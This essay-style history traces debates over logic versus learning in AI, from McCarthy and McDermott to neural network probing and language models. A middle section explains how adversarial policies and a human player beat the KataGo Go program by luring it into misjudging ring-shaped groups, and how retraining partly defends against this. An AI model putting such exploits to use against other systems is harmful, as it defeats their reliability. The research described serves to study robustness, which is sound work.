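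The last line uses McCarthy's "ab", which he introduced after Hayes wrote. Hayes acknowledged that defaults needed more than ordinary logic, and thought a machine would have to reason about what it did and did not know.

The translation leaves out the advice attached to the frame, such as which other frame to try if the guests are all in black. Hayes thought this advice concerned how a program runs, which he considered separate from what it knows. Minsky objected to separating them. Hayes's reply is therefore convincing about the content of frames and makes the claim that they had replaced logic look exaggerated, but it does not answer the question of control. The matter seemed closed at MIT, where *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* described a paradigm shift away from uniform search and "logistic techniques" that had proved hopelessly inefficient.

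### McDermott's change of mind

McDermott had by then changed sides. After Conniver he worked on logic, and around 1980 he and Jon Doyle published one of the first nonmonotonic logics. In "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987) he gave up the logicist position, with evident regret. He set out the argument he had once accepted roughly as follows:

1. Programs need a great deal of knowledge.
2. A program must represent this knowledge somehow.
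3. Researchers can and should write the knowledge down before they write the programs.
4. To check what they have written without a program, they need a notation with an exact meaning, so that they can work out what follows from it.
5. This check is useful only if a large part of thinking consists of deduction.

McDermott denied the last step, writing that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". Someone who sees an empty soda cup concludes that somebody drank the soda, although it could have been spilled. People also adopt plans that they cannot prove will work. If most inferences are like these, knowing what follows from a set of axioms does little to show whether the axioms contain the right knowledge. McDermott concluded that researchers have to write programs to find out.

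McDermott considered six defences of logic and rejected them all. One was to add a "metatheory", a set of sentences about which deductions to make, much as McCarthy had proposed for heuristics in 1958. He objected that there is nothing to say about this idea in general and too much in any particular case. A metatheory that could control deduction in any way would be a program. Another defence was nonmonotonic logic, which he no longer trusted after the Yale shooting problem.

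McCarthy drafted a reply in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He agreed that the inference from the soda cup involves more than deduction, but said that deduction is an essential part of it. He seems right that people planning within a simplified model of a situation do something very like proving that the plan will work, but that deciding whether the model fits the world also takes other kinds of reasoning. He conceded that nobody had yet managed to write down what people know separately from how they use it, because no one had a general enough notation. He did not think a metatheory was a defence, since the theory it controls has to be sound too.

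He ended by writing that the only way to beat the logicists was to find a much better method that "isn't just logic in disguise". He bet that anyone who devised a general way to express and communicate common sense would end up reintroducing most of logic.

*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), an unsigned draft among McCarthy's files, answers McDermott's claim about interesting inferences more directly. Someone who has never studied geometry may see by intuition alone that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, but the same conclusion became a deduction once people had invented deductive geometry. Recognising that a program tests for prime numbers likewise became a deduction only after researchers had given programming languages an exact meaning. On this view, the important question is which inferences a machine could usefully make by deduction, and extending deduction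 to each new subject may take many years. This weakens McDermott's claim as a prediction, though the draft also concedes that the work had not been done for most of everyday life.

Several commentators thought McDermott had given up too much or too little. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, joked about former Communists and defrocked priests, but found McDermott too reasonable to be compared with them. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, agreed that most reasoning is not deduction. He observed that two agents with the same beliefs can be "intelligent or stupid, competent or comatose", depending on what they want. He argued that because reasoning is an activity, a machine needs preferences and plans to choose among the countless inferences it could draw. Brachman and Levesque later made a similar point about systems like Cyc. But Doyle thought researchers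 could write down these preferences and plans in advance too, and saw no reason to start programming at once.

Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, compared McDermott to a child who has stopped believing in Santa Claus and hopes somebody will find a flaw in the evidence. They thought logic was useful for showing that a line of reasoning is sound, but not for finding it. From their experience with expert systems, they also denied that one can write the knowledge down first, because experts often recognise what is missing only when they see a program do something stupid. They argued that one cannot simply add new facts anywhere, because each has to go where the program will use it. In their words, "it takes knowledge to add knowledge". That contradicts McCarthy's hope that a teacher could improve a machine without knowing much about its insides.

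Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, considered inconsistency the deeper problem. One theory of a nuclear power plant might imply that it will be safe on a certain date, and another that it will not. A company that wants both high profits and a large market share has a reason to raise its price and a reason not to. Deduction cannot settle either conflict. McCarthy's contexts would let a machine store both power plant theories without contradiction, but the machine would still need a way to decide which one to trust. Hewitt proposed debate and negotiation for that purpose. He accepted that deduction is extremely useful inside a single small theory, where anyone can check a proof from its text alone. Hewitt (2009), in *A historical perspective on developing foundations for iInfo information systems*, still held that information from many sources is always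 inconsistent in practice.

None of these objections applies to McCarthy's claim that an abstraction must be simple to represent. McDermott accepted that programs must represent a lot of knowledge, and a machine that stores knowledge as sentences need not rely on deduction alone to draw conclusions from them. Lenhart Schubert, in the lecture notes *McDermott's discussion of NLP*, calls it a common mistake to assume that symbolic propositions allow only deductive reasoning. For example, a machine could store the sentence "drinking empties a cup" and, given an empty cup, guess that someone drank from it. Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, credited logicists with drawing attention to the content of minds and the vocabulary needed to express it, but rejected what he called their dream of describing knowledge independently of its use.

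### Dreyfus on skill

Dreyfus, a philosopher influenced by Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, questioned whether stated knowledge underlies everyday behaviour. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he attributed four assumptions to AI researchers, which *A Historical Interaction between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (2022) lists as biological, psychological, epistemological and ontological. The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can capture all intelligent behaviour, and the ontological one is that the world consists of separate facts that a machine could store. Dreyfus held that facts make sense only against a background of bodily skills and social practices, which people have without ever stating them.

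One of his arguments was that applying a rule requires further rules. To follow "bring a present to a party", a guest has to recognise what counts as a party and as a suitable present. If more rules settle this, the same question arises about them, so at some point people must simply know what to do. This argument is not decisive against machines, because a computer does not need a rule to carry out its basic instructions. A more serious question is how it would find the relevant rule among millions, but Bar-Hillel had already asked that.

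His argument about skill was more original. With his brother Stuart, he described in *Mind over Machine* (1986) how people learn to drive or play chess. Beginners follow rules they have been taught, such as the speed at which to change gear. Experts stop consulting rules and respond to the whole situation. The brothers had an international chess master, Julio Kaplan, add numbers read to him at about one per second while he played at five seconds a move. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that strong play does not require conscious calculation. But the test involved only one player, and it cannot show whether his brain was using stored descriptions he was unaware of.

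McCarthy answered Dreyfus in a 1996 review of the book's later edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*. Dreyfus had called symbolic AI a degenerating research programme, and McCarthy questioned how Dreyfus could know, since Dreyfus did not claim to have studied much of the recent literature. McCarthy defended only the logical branch, in which researchers had formalised nonmonotonic reasoning and begun to formalise context. This was a fair answer to the charge that nothing had happened since the 1960s, but it did not explain how sentences could capture an expert's skill. McCarthy and Hayes had already conceded this difficulty in the case of faces.

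Dreyfus also conceded that computers could handle simple formal tasks, and his account of skill starts with learning by being told. He had some hopes for neural networks as well. According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), the Dreyfus brothers defended the holistic inspiration of connectionism in 1988, while criticising symbolic AI over its treatment of everyday knowledge. So Dreyfus was mainly attacking McCarthy's premise that language is the only known way to express abstractions. An expert's skill might still have a simple representation that isn't linguistic, but neither man had a way to find out.

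### Brooks's robots and Kirsh's reply

Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots to show how much a machine can do without a model of the world. His paper "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) described a layered design. In his first robot, Allen, the lowest layer kept it from hitting things, the second made it wander, and the third made it look for distant places and head towards them. Each layer consisted of simple finite-state machines connected by wires. A higher layer could override some signals in the layers below, which otherwise kept running. McCarthy had given up on finite automata years earlier because one could not represent knowledge in their structure, but Brooks used them because he thought his robots did not need to represent knowledge.

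Another robot, Herbert, collected empty soda cans from desks in the laboratory. Its vision system steered it until a can was in front of the arm, but did not signal to the arm that a can was there. The arm started to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. No part of the robot stored a plan or a map with cans on it. The robot could look at the desk again whenever it needed information.

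Brooks also criticised how researchers used abstraction. When they wrote that a person can sit on a chair, or that a monkey can climb on a box, they had already recognised the objects and discarded every irrelevant detail. He called this "the essence of intelligence and the hard part of the problems being solved", and objected that people had done it for the machine. The criticism is justified and also applies to the airport example, but McCarthy had never claimed that the advice taker would initially find its own abstractions.

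The robots do count against a broader reading of his argument. Adding one layer gave Allen an interesting new behaviour without changing the existing layers or using any sentences, which is close to McCarthy's requirement that changes in behaviour be simple to express. However, engineers designed every layer, and they had to understand the lower ones well enough to know which signals to override. The robots did not discover any abstractions, and Brooks listed whether such a system could learn as an open question. He also did not know how many layers one could add before their interactions became unmanageable.

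In "Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?", published alongside Brooks's paper, David Kirsh agreed that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, and that a creature whose senses pick out the right features of its surroundings can do a lot without concepts. But he argued that some tasks depend on things a creature cannot currently perceive, such as taking precautions against a future danger or following a new recipe. If someone asked Herbert to leave the cans on Anna's desk until she returned from holiday, nothing Herbert could sense would distinguish that desk from the others. Kirsh added that even where concepts are not necessary, they can make perception, learning and control computationally simpler, an argument in the spirit of McCarthy's 1958 paper.

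McCarthy similarly wrote in *Philosophical and Scientific Presuppositions of Logical AI* that robots that react directly to their inputs are inadequate for human-level intelligence, because too many important things cannot be observed directly. He presented this as a scientific claim rather than a philosophical one, so experiments could prove him wrong. Jonathan Connell, the engineer who built Herbert as a student of Brooks's, was working three decades later on the robot advice taker that people could teach about tigers.

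## Abstractions that neural networks learn from examples

Brooks left open whether a machine without stated knowledge could learn. By then other researchers were training connectionist networks, neural networks that learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections between simple units. These networks contain no sentences. If they can still discover abstractions, then either McCarthy was wrong that a machine must represent abstractions simply, or a simple representation need not be a sentence.

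### Smolensky and McCarthy in 1988

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, distinguished between rule-following and intuition. A physics student works through a formula step by step, while an expert often just sees the answer. Rules can be stated in words, so many people can use them and check the results. Smolensky proposed that intuition instead works through a network in which a concept such as "kitchen" is a pattern of activity over many units, each of which takes part in many other patterns. Rules stated in words describe such a network only approximately, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum theory. He offered this as a hypothesis and wrote that the power of connectionist networks was still essentially unknown.

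In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, a commentary published with Smolensky's article, McCarthy (1987) found the idea plausible enough to explore. His own work explored the opposite conjecture, that even creativity can be programmed with symbols. He set aside how networks learn and asked what knowledge they contain after training.

He accused them of a "propositional fixation" left over from the pattern recognition of the 1950s. One network classified rooms using inputs such as whether the room contained a stove, and every input described the same single room. McCarthy's counterexample was a butler's pantry, which people identify by its position, with the kitchen on one side and the dining room on the other. In logic this takes one sentence:

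adjoins(x, y) ∧ kitchen(y) ∧ adjoins(x, z) ∧ diningroom(z) → pantry(x)

The rule's variables can stand for any rooms in any house. No set of weights would express this rule, because the network must give the same answer for any two rooms with the same contents, wherever they are. A designer could add an input for every pair of rooms that might adjoin, or 45 inputs for a house with ten rooms. But this would be a new network, and it would have to learn the rule separately for each room unless it shared weights between rooms. McCarthy wrote that the old network might have "no salvage value".

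McCarthy's other criticism was that neural networks lacked elaboration tolerance, a term he was already using. NETtalk, a network with 20,000 weights, had learned to read English aloud, but nobody could simply tell it a new fact. When people learn that Q stands for "ch" and X for "sh" in the official spelling of Chinese names, they can apply this immediately. McCarthy thought they could hardly be doing so by instantly adjusting thousands of connections.

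Smolensky conceded that both criticisms "seem to be on target". Researchers gave each network barely enough representational power for its task, so they had to scrap it when the task grew slightly. He blamed the immaturity of the field and pointed to work on relations, including units that stand for a combination of a role and whatever fills it. For the Chinese names, he proposed using two networks. One would store the new rule at once and take over when the other, already trained to read, failed to settle on a pronunciation. Practice would then slowly retrain the second network. He predicted that people would make more mistakes if the rule were about letters with familiar sounds, such as T and K. He did not know whether anyone could build such a system.

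McCarthy (1988), in *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)*, found a gap in this answer. Some foreign words are spelled exactly like English ones, and only the context shows that they should be pronounced differently. The trained reader would presumably settle on the English pronunciation quickly, so the rule would never be applied.

Garcez (2005), who works on combining networks with logic, revisited the commentary seventeen years later and thought fewer of its challenges remained, though progress had been slow. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has since largely resolved the objection about relations, because it compares every item in its input with other items and uses the same weights wherever they appear. A language model can also follow a sentence about Q in its prompt without changing its weights, although it has more trouble using facts it learned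 in training.

### Appearance and reality

McCarthy later made a broader complaint in a London talk on the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, reported in *The elephant in the dark* (2006). He said that most machine learning research had dealt with classifying appearances, and he thought that a robot also has to work out the reality behind them. His main example from science was atoms, which are as real as dogs but harder to observe. People developed the atomic theory long before they knew how big atoms were. A program that looks only for relations among its observations has no basis for inferring that atoms exist.

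At McCarthy's suggestion, Stephen Muggleton and Ramon Otero had been working on a puzzle in which a program must infer a hidden three-dimensional object from a two-dimensional display. Muggleton is a founder of inductive logic programming, so this approach still used logic. *John McCarthy's Home Page* also describes "phenomenal data mining", which means searching for relations between data and the phenomena behind them. In its supermarket example, the sales records do not identify customers, but a program given the fact that customers exist could infer which purchases probably came from the same customer.

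### Reading concepts out of AlphaZero

A network's answers do not reveal whether it has found an abstraction, so researchers look at its internal activity. At any layer this activity is a list of numbers, a₁ to aₙ. A linear probe is a weighted sum of them:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

To test whether a network represents a concept such as "the king is in danger", researchers label many chess positions and record the network's activity for each. They then build a probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activity as a score. They choose weights that make the scores match the labels and test the probe on new positions. If it succeeds, the concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity, and activity further along that direction indicates more of the concept.

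McGrath and colleagues applied such probes to Google DeepMind's AlphaZero in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, first released in 2021. AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Many of the concepts they probed for, including king safety and threats, came from the handwritten scoring function of Stockfish, a conventional chess program. The team probed every layer at many points in training and found that many of these concepts became readable as AlphaZero learned. When they approximated its evaluation of positions by a weighted count of the pieces, the weights approached the standard values, such as three pawns for a bishop and five for a rook. AlphaZero developed its own features, whereas Samuel had supplied the features for his program and let it learn the weights.

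One layer of AlphaZero holds 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in all, so a direction can be very long when written out but still simple for the network to use. The network's units take weighted sums, so later layers can use a concept more or less directly if it is a direction, and a small change to a weight changes how much the concept counts. This fits McCarthy's condition, with patterns of activity in place of sentences. His 1988 notes suggest that he would not have objected to spreading a concept over many units. He imagined an ordinary computer running LISP with a holographic memory, in which no particular place holds any instruction, and remarked that "mere lack of localization doesn't amount to much".

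A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the concept. The material balance in chess is a weighted sum of the pieces on the board, so a probe can compute it from the raw board before the network has learned anything. A probe may also compute a concept that the network never computes itself, or detect something that usually accompanies the concept. A stronger test is to change the network's activity along the direction the probe found and see whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* cites the AlphaZero study but still treats the extent of such learning as an open question.

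Researchers have done this with the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, so it never saw a board. Linear probes did badly at telling whether a square held a black or a white piece, though more complex probes did well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then used linear probes to tell whether the piece belonged to the player whose turn it was, and these were almost perfectly accurate. The players take turns, so a piece is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "theirs" on White's. No weighted sum can express this either-or combination, just as none can express the opposition in checkers. The network did represent the pieces simply, but as "mine" or "theirs" rather than as black or white.

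When Nanda and colleagues changed the network's internal activity so that a piece switched sides, its predictions changed to match the altered board, which shows that the network used the board it had inferred. McCarthy had asked for programs that find the reality behind appearances, and this network did so, though only in the very small world of a board game.

Other networks predict appearances accurately without finding the reality behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces acting on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation and implied different laws for different samples of solar systems. The network could apparently predict positions without learning Newton's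 law, even though the law fits in one short line of algebra.

Language models can contain usable abstractions too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas, which the prompt did not mention. When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", which is evidence that the model used the representation to produce its answer.

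### Teaching grandmasters a machine's concepts

The first AlphaZero study looked for concepts that people already had. Schut and colleagues looked for new ones in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, published in 2025. AlphaZero's search compares the line of play it prefers in a position with lines it rejects, and the researchers looked for a direction v such that

v · a(preferred line) > v · a(rejected line)

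across many such comparisons. Here a is the network's activity and the dot stands for a weighted sum.

To exclude familiar ideas, they kept only directions that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. They also tested whether each concept could be taught. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which did not yet play the relevant moves, on examples of the concept, and kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in new positions.

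Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves in those positions, all four did better on new ones. The evidence is limited, because there were only four grandmasters and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's moves. AlphaZero had found the concepts without language, and the grandmasters learned from examples, with no sentence that stated the idea. McCarthy had said in 1958 that language was the only known way to express abstractions, but if this result holds up, examples can also convey at least some of them.

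### How to beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling all of them.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program did not play Go well, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring KataGo into serious blunders.

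People can use the same trick. According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the attacker makes a small group that is just able to survive inside KataGo's territory. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of stones, and the attacker loosely surrounds that ring. KataGo can keep estimating its chance of winning at more than 99% until a move or two before it loses the ring. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* reported that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. He used a weakness that the attacking program had found by playing over a million games against it.

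*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, reports similar blind spots in the programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Fine Art. The attacker trained against KataGo won only about 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo. But Pelrine beat Leela Zero by hand, so the attacker probably won so rarely because its play was closely fitted to KataGo.

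### Why rings confuse the programs

Stuart Russell, whose page counts for the rules of chess favoured logic so strongly, was one of the researchers behind the attack. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate subcommittee that such results suggest that deep networks may fail to generalise to situations unlike their training data. In lectures he has been more specific. He considers deep networks to be circuits, and argues that a circuit has no compact way to define a connected group. Two rules are enough in a language like Prolog:

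1. connected(x, y) if adjacent(x, y) and same_colour(x, y)
2. connected(x, z) if adjacent(x, y) and same_colour(x, y) and connected(y, z)

The second rule applies to its own results, so it covers groups of every size and shape. (Predicate logic needs an addition such as sets to express this, as it does for counting.) A circuit has a fixed number of layers and no variables, so it has to learn what "connected" means case by case, and its training may include very few large rings.

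This is McCarthy's 1958 argument applied to a modern system. Nim, a related game in which players take objects from heaps, offers a purer case. The player to move will lose against perfect play if every column contains an even number of ones when the heap sizes are written in binary. *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks* (2024) explains why networks like AlphaZero's should be relatively poor at this by comparing them with circuits of "and" and "or" gates that have a fixed number of layers. Such circuits cannot compute parity, which is whether the number of ones is even or odd, at a reasonable size. However, units that take weighted sums are more powerful than these gates and can compute parity with few layers. So a network could represent the rule, and the difficulty must lie at least partly in learning it.

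David Wu, who created KataGo, has a more detailed explanation of the Go defeats. In each layer of KataGo's network, a point on the board mostly exchanges information with its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could pass running totals from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree. In a ring, the totals can return to where they started, so the network counts some liberties more than once and overestimates how safe the group is.

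Wu found that the misjudgement often disappeared when he broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded, which is good evidence that the ring itself causes it. He estimated that large rings in real danger occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so a method that fails only on rings has almost no effect on the network's results in training. KataGo's designers had also supplied part of the abstraction by hand, using ordinary code to mark for the network which groups have one, two or three liberties. That may be why it detects the danger so late.

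Cohen offers a different explanation in *The weakness of AI Go programs*. People can study a local fight and use the result to revise their view of the whole position, but current Go programs have no mechanism for this. They usually win anyway because their initial evaluations are so good. Both explanations could be right, since Cohen's helps explain why more search does not always keep KataGo from losing, and Wu's explains why rings are the problem.

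In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested a transformer, which can link distant points on the board directly, and found that it was also vulnerable to the ring attack. This is evidence that the neighbour-to-neighbour design is not the only cause. The result is consistent with Russell's explanation, because a transformer also has a fixed number of layers, but it is equally consistent with a lack of rings in the training games.

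The programs do represent some Go concepts well. A ladder is a zigzag chase that can cross the whole board, and a single distant stone can decide whether it succeeds. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* identifies a very small set of components in Leela Zero that produce its evaluation of ladders. A comment on that work mentions older discoveries of positions in which Leela Zero failed to detect that a large group was one move from capture. A network can thus have a compact mechanism for one concept and an unreliable substitute for another that people find more basic.

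### Retraining against the attack

Wu's team began using positions that already contained rings as the starting point for a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's practice games. Within two months, KataGo's evaluations of many such positions had changed dramatically. FAR AI, the research organisation behind the attack, then trained a new attacker against a version from December 2023. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that this attacker won 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move and 27% when it examined 65,536. The researchers had estimated that an earlier version of KataGo was superhuman when it examined only about 128 positions per move.

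Tseng and colleagues also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining. None of their defences withstood newly trained attackers, and most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, but FAR AI found that defending against any one fixed attack was quick and easy. The retrained programs seem to have learned about particular rings without learning a general concept of a group. McCarthy's complaint about NETtalk also applies here, because nobody could tell KataGo how to count the liberties of a ring. Someone had to generate suitable positions and retrain it.

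### The bitter lesson and the neurosymbolic reply

Researchers could respond by building the missing concept into the program. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, warned against this in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into their systems, which satisfies them and helps at first. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and search and learning, general methods that can use more of it, eventually work better. In chess, deep search beat systems based on human understanding of the game, and learning from self-play greatly improved Go programs. Similar changes happened in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton wanted machines that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

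Sutton's essay makes a strong case against Cyc and other large collections of handwritten knowledge, but a weaker one against McCarthy's claim about representation. McCarthy also wanted machines to discover things, and a machine that discovers its own abstractions still has to represent them somehow. Brooks replied to Sutton that people had designed the networks that succeeded at vision, including their use of the same weights all over an image. That design makes "the same pattern in another place" simple to represent. On this view, researchers still supply knowledge, but they do it by designing the architecture instead of writing down facts.

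Neurosymbolic AI combines learned networks with explicit symbols and rules. Its supporters can point to Sutton's own examples. Russell described AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a traditional game-playing system that searches a tree of moves and uses networks to choose branches and judge positions. In *David beats Go-liath*, Marcus took the defeats of AlphaGo's successors as a reminder that "deep" refers to the number of layers in a network, not to conceptual depth.

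AlphaProof wrote its mathematical Olympiad proofs in the formal language Lean, but in 2025 general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems by reasoning in ordinary language. Networks therefore do not need a formal language to find difficult proofs. But a proof checker such as Lean lets people trust a long machine-written proof without following every step. The neurosymbolic case is therefore strong where an answer needs checking, but weaker as a claim that a machine must search for the answer in logic.

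Language models also complicate the contrast between learning and language. AlphaZero trained without human games, so it found its chess concepts itself. Language models learn mostly from text, in which people have already expressed many abstractions. Sutton said in a 2025 interview that this puts a great deal of human knowledge into the system. The models' success is consistent with McCarthy's high opinion of language as a medium for abstractions, though they do not store what they learn as sentences of logic.

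### How general current language models are

The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* argues that deep learning models, which it describes as large curves fitted to data, can store information but struggle to adapt to anything new. Its lead author, François Chollet, had designed a test of this ability to adapt in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each problem shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Learning an abstraction from a few examples is close to what McCarthy wanted from a machine.

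Early language models solved almost none of these problems. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length in words before it answers, scored 75.7%, though it had trained on the public practice problems. The test's organisers released a harder version in 2025, and the best score by a language model on it rose from about 3% to over 50% by the end of the year. The textbook's description may fit a network that answers in a single pass, like KataGo's without its search, but it fits poorly with models that can try out a rule, reject it and try another. It fits even worse with AlphaEvolve's new method for multiplying matrices, because nobody had written that method down for a model to store.

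Current language models show McCarthy's two symptoms of missing generality far less than any system he knew. This is probably the kind of nonlogical success that he said might discourage him.

Language models generalize unevenly. They make errors on altered puzzles and have trouble with facts they learned in a single wording. The orbit experiment also gives a reason not to infer from a model's accurate predictions that it understands causes. But unlike KataGo, language models can write in other languages, such as programming languages, when their own representations work badly. For example, a current model asked to count the liberties of a ring of stones can write a short program that marks each stone it visits and so counts every liberty once.
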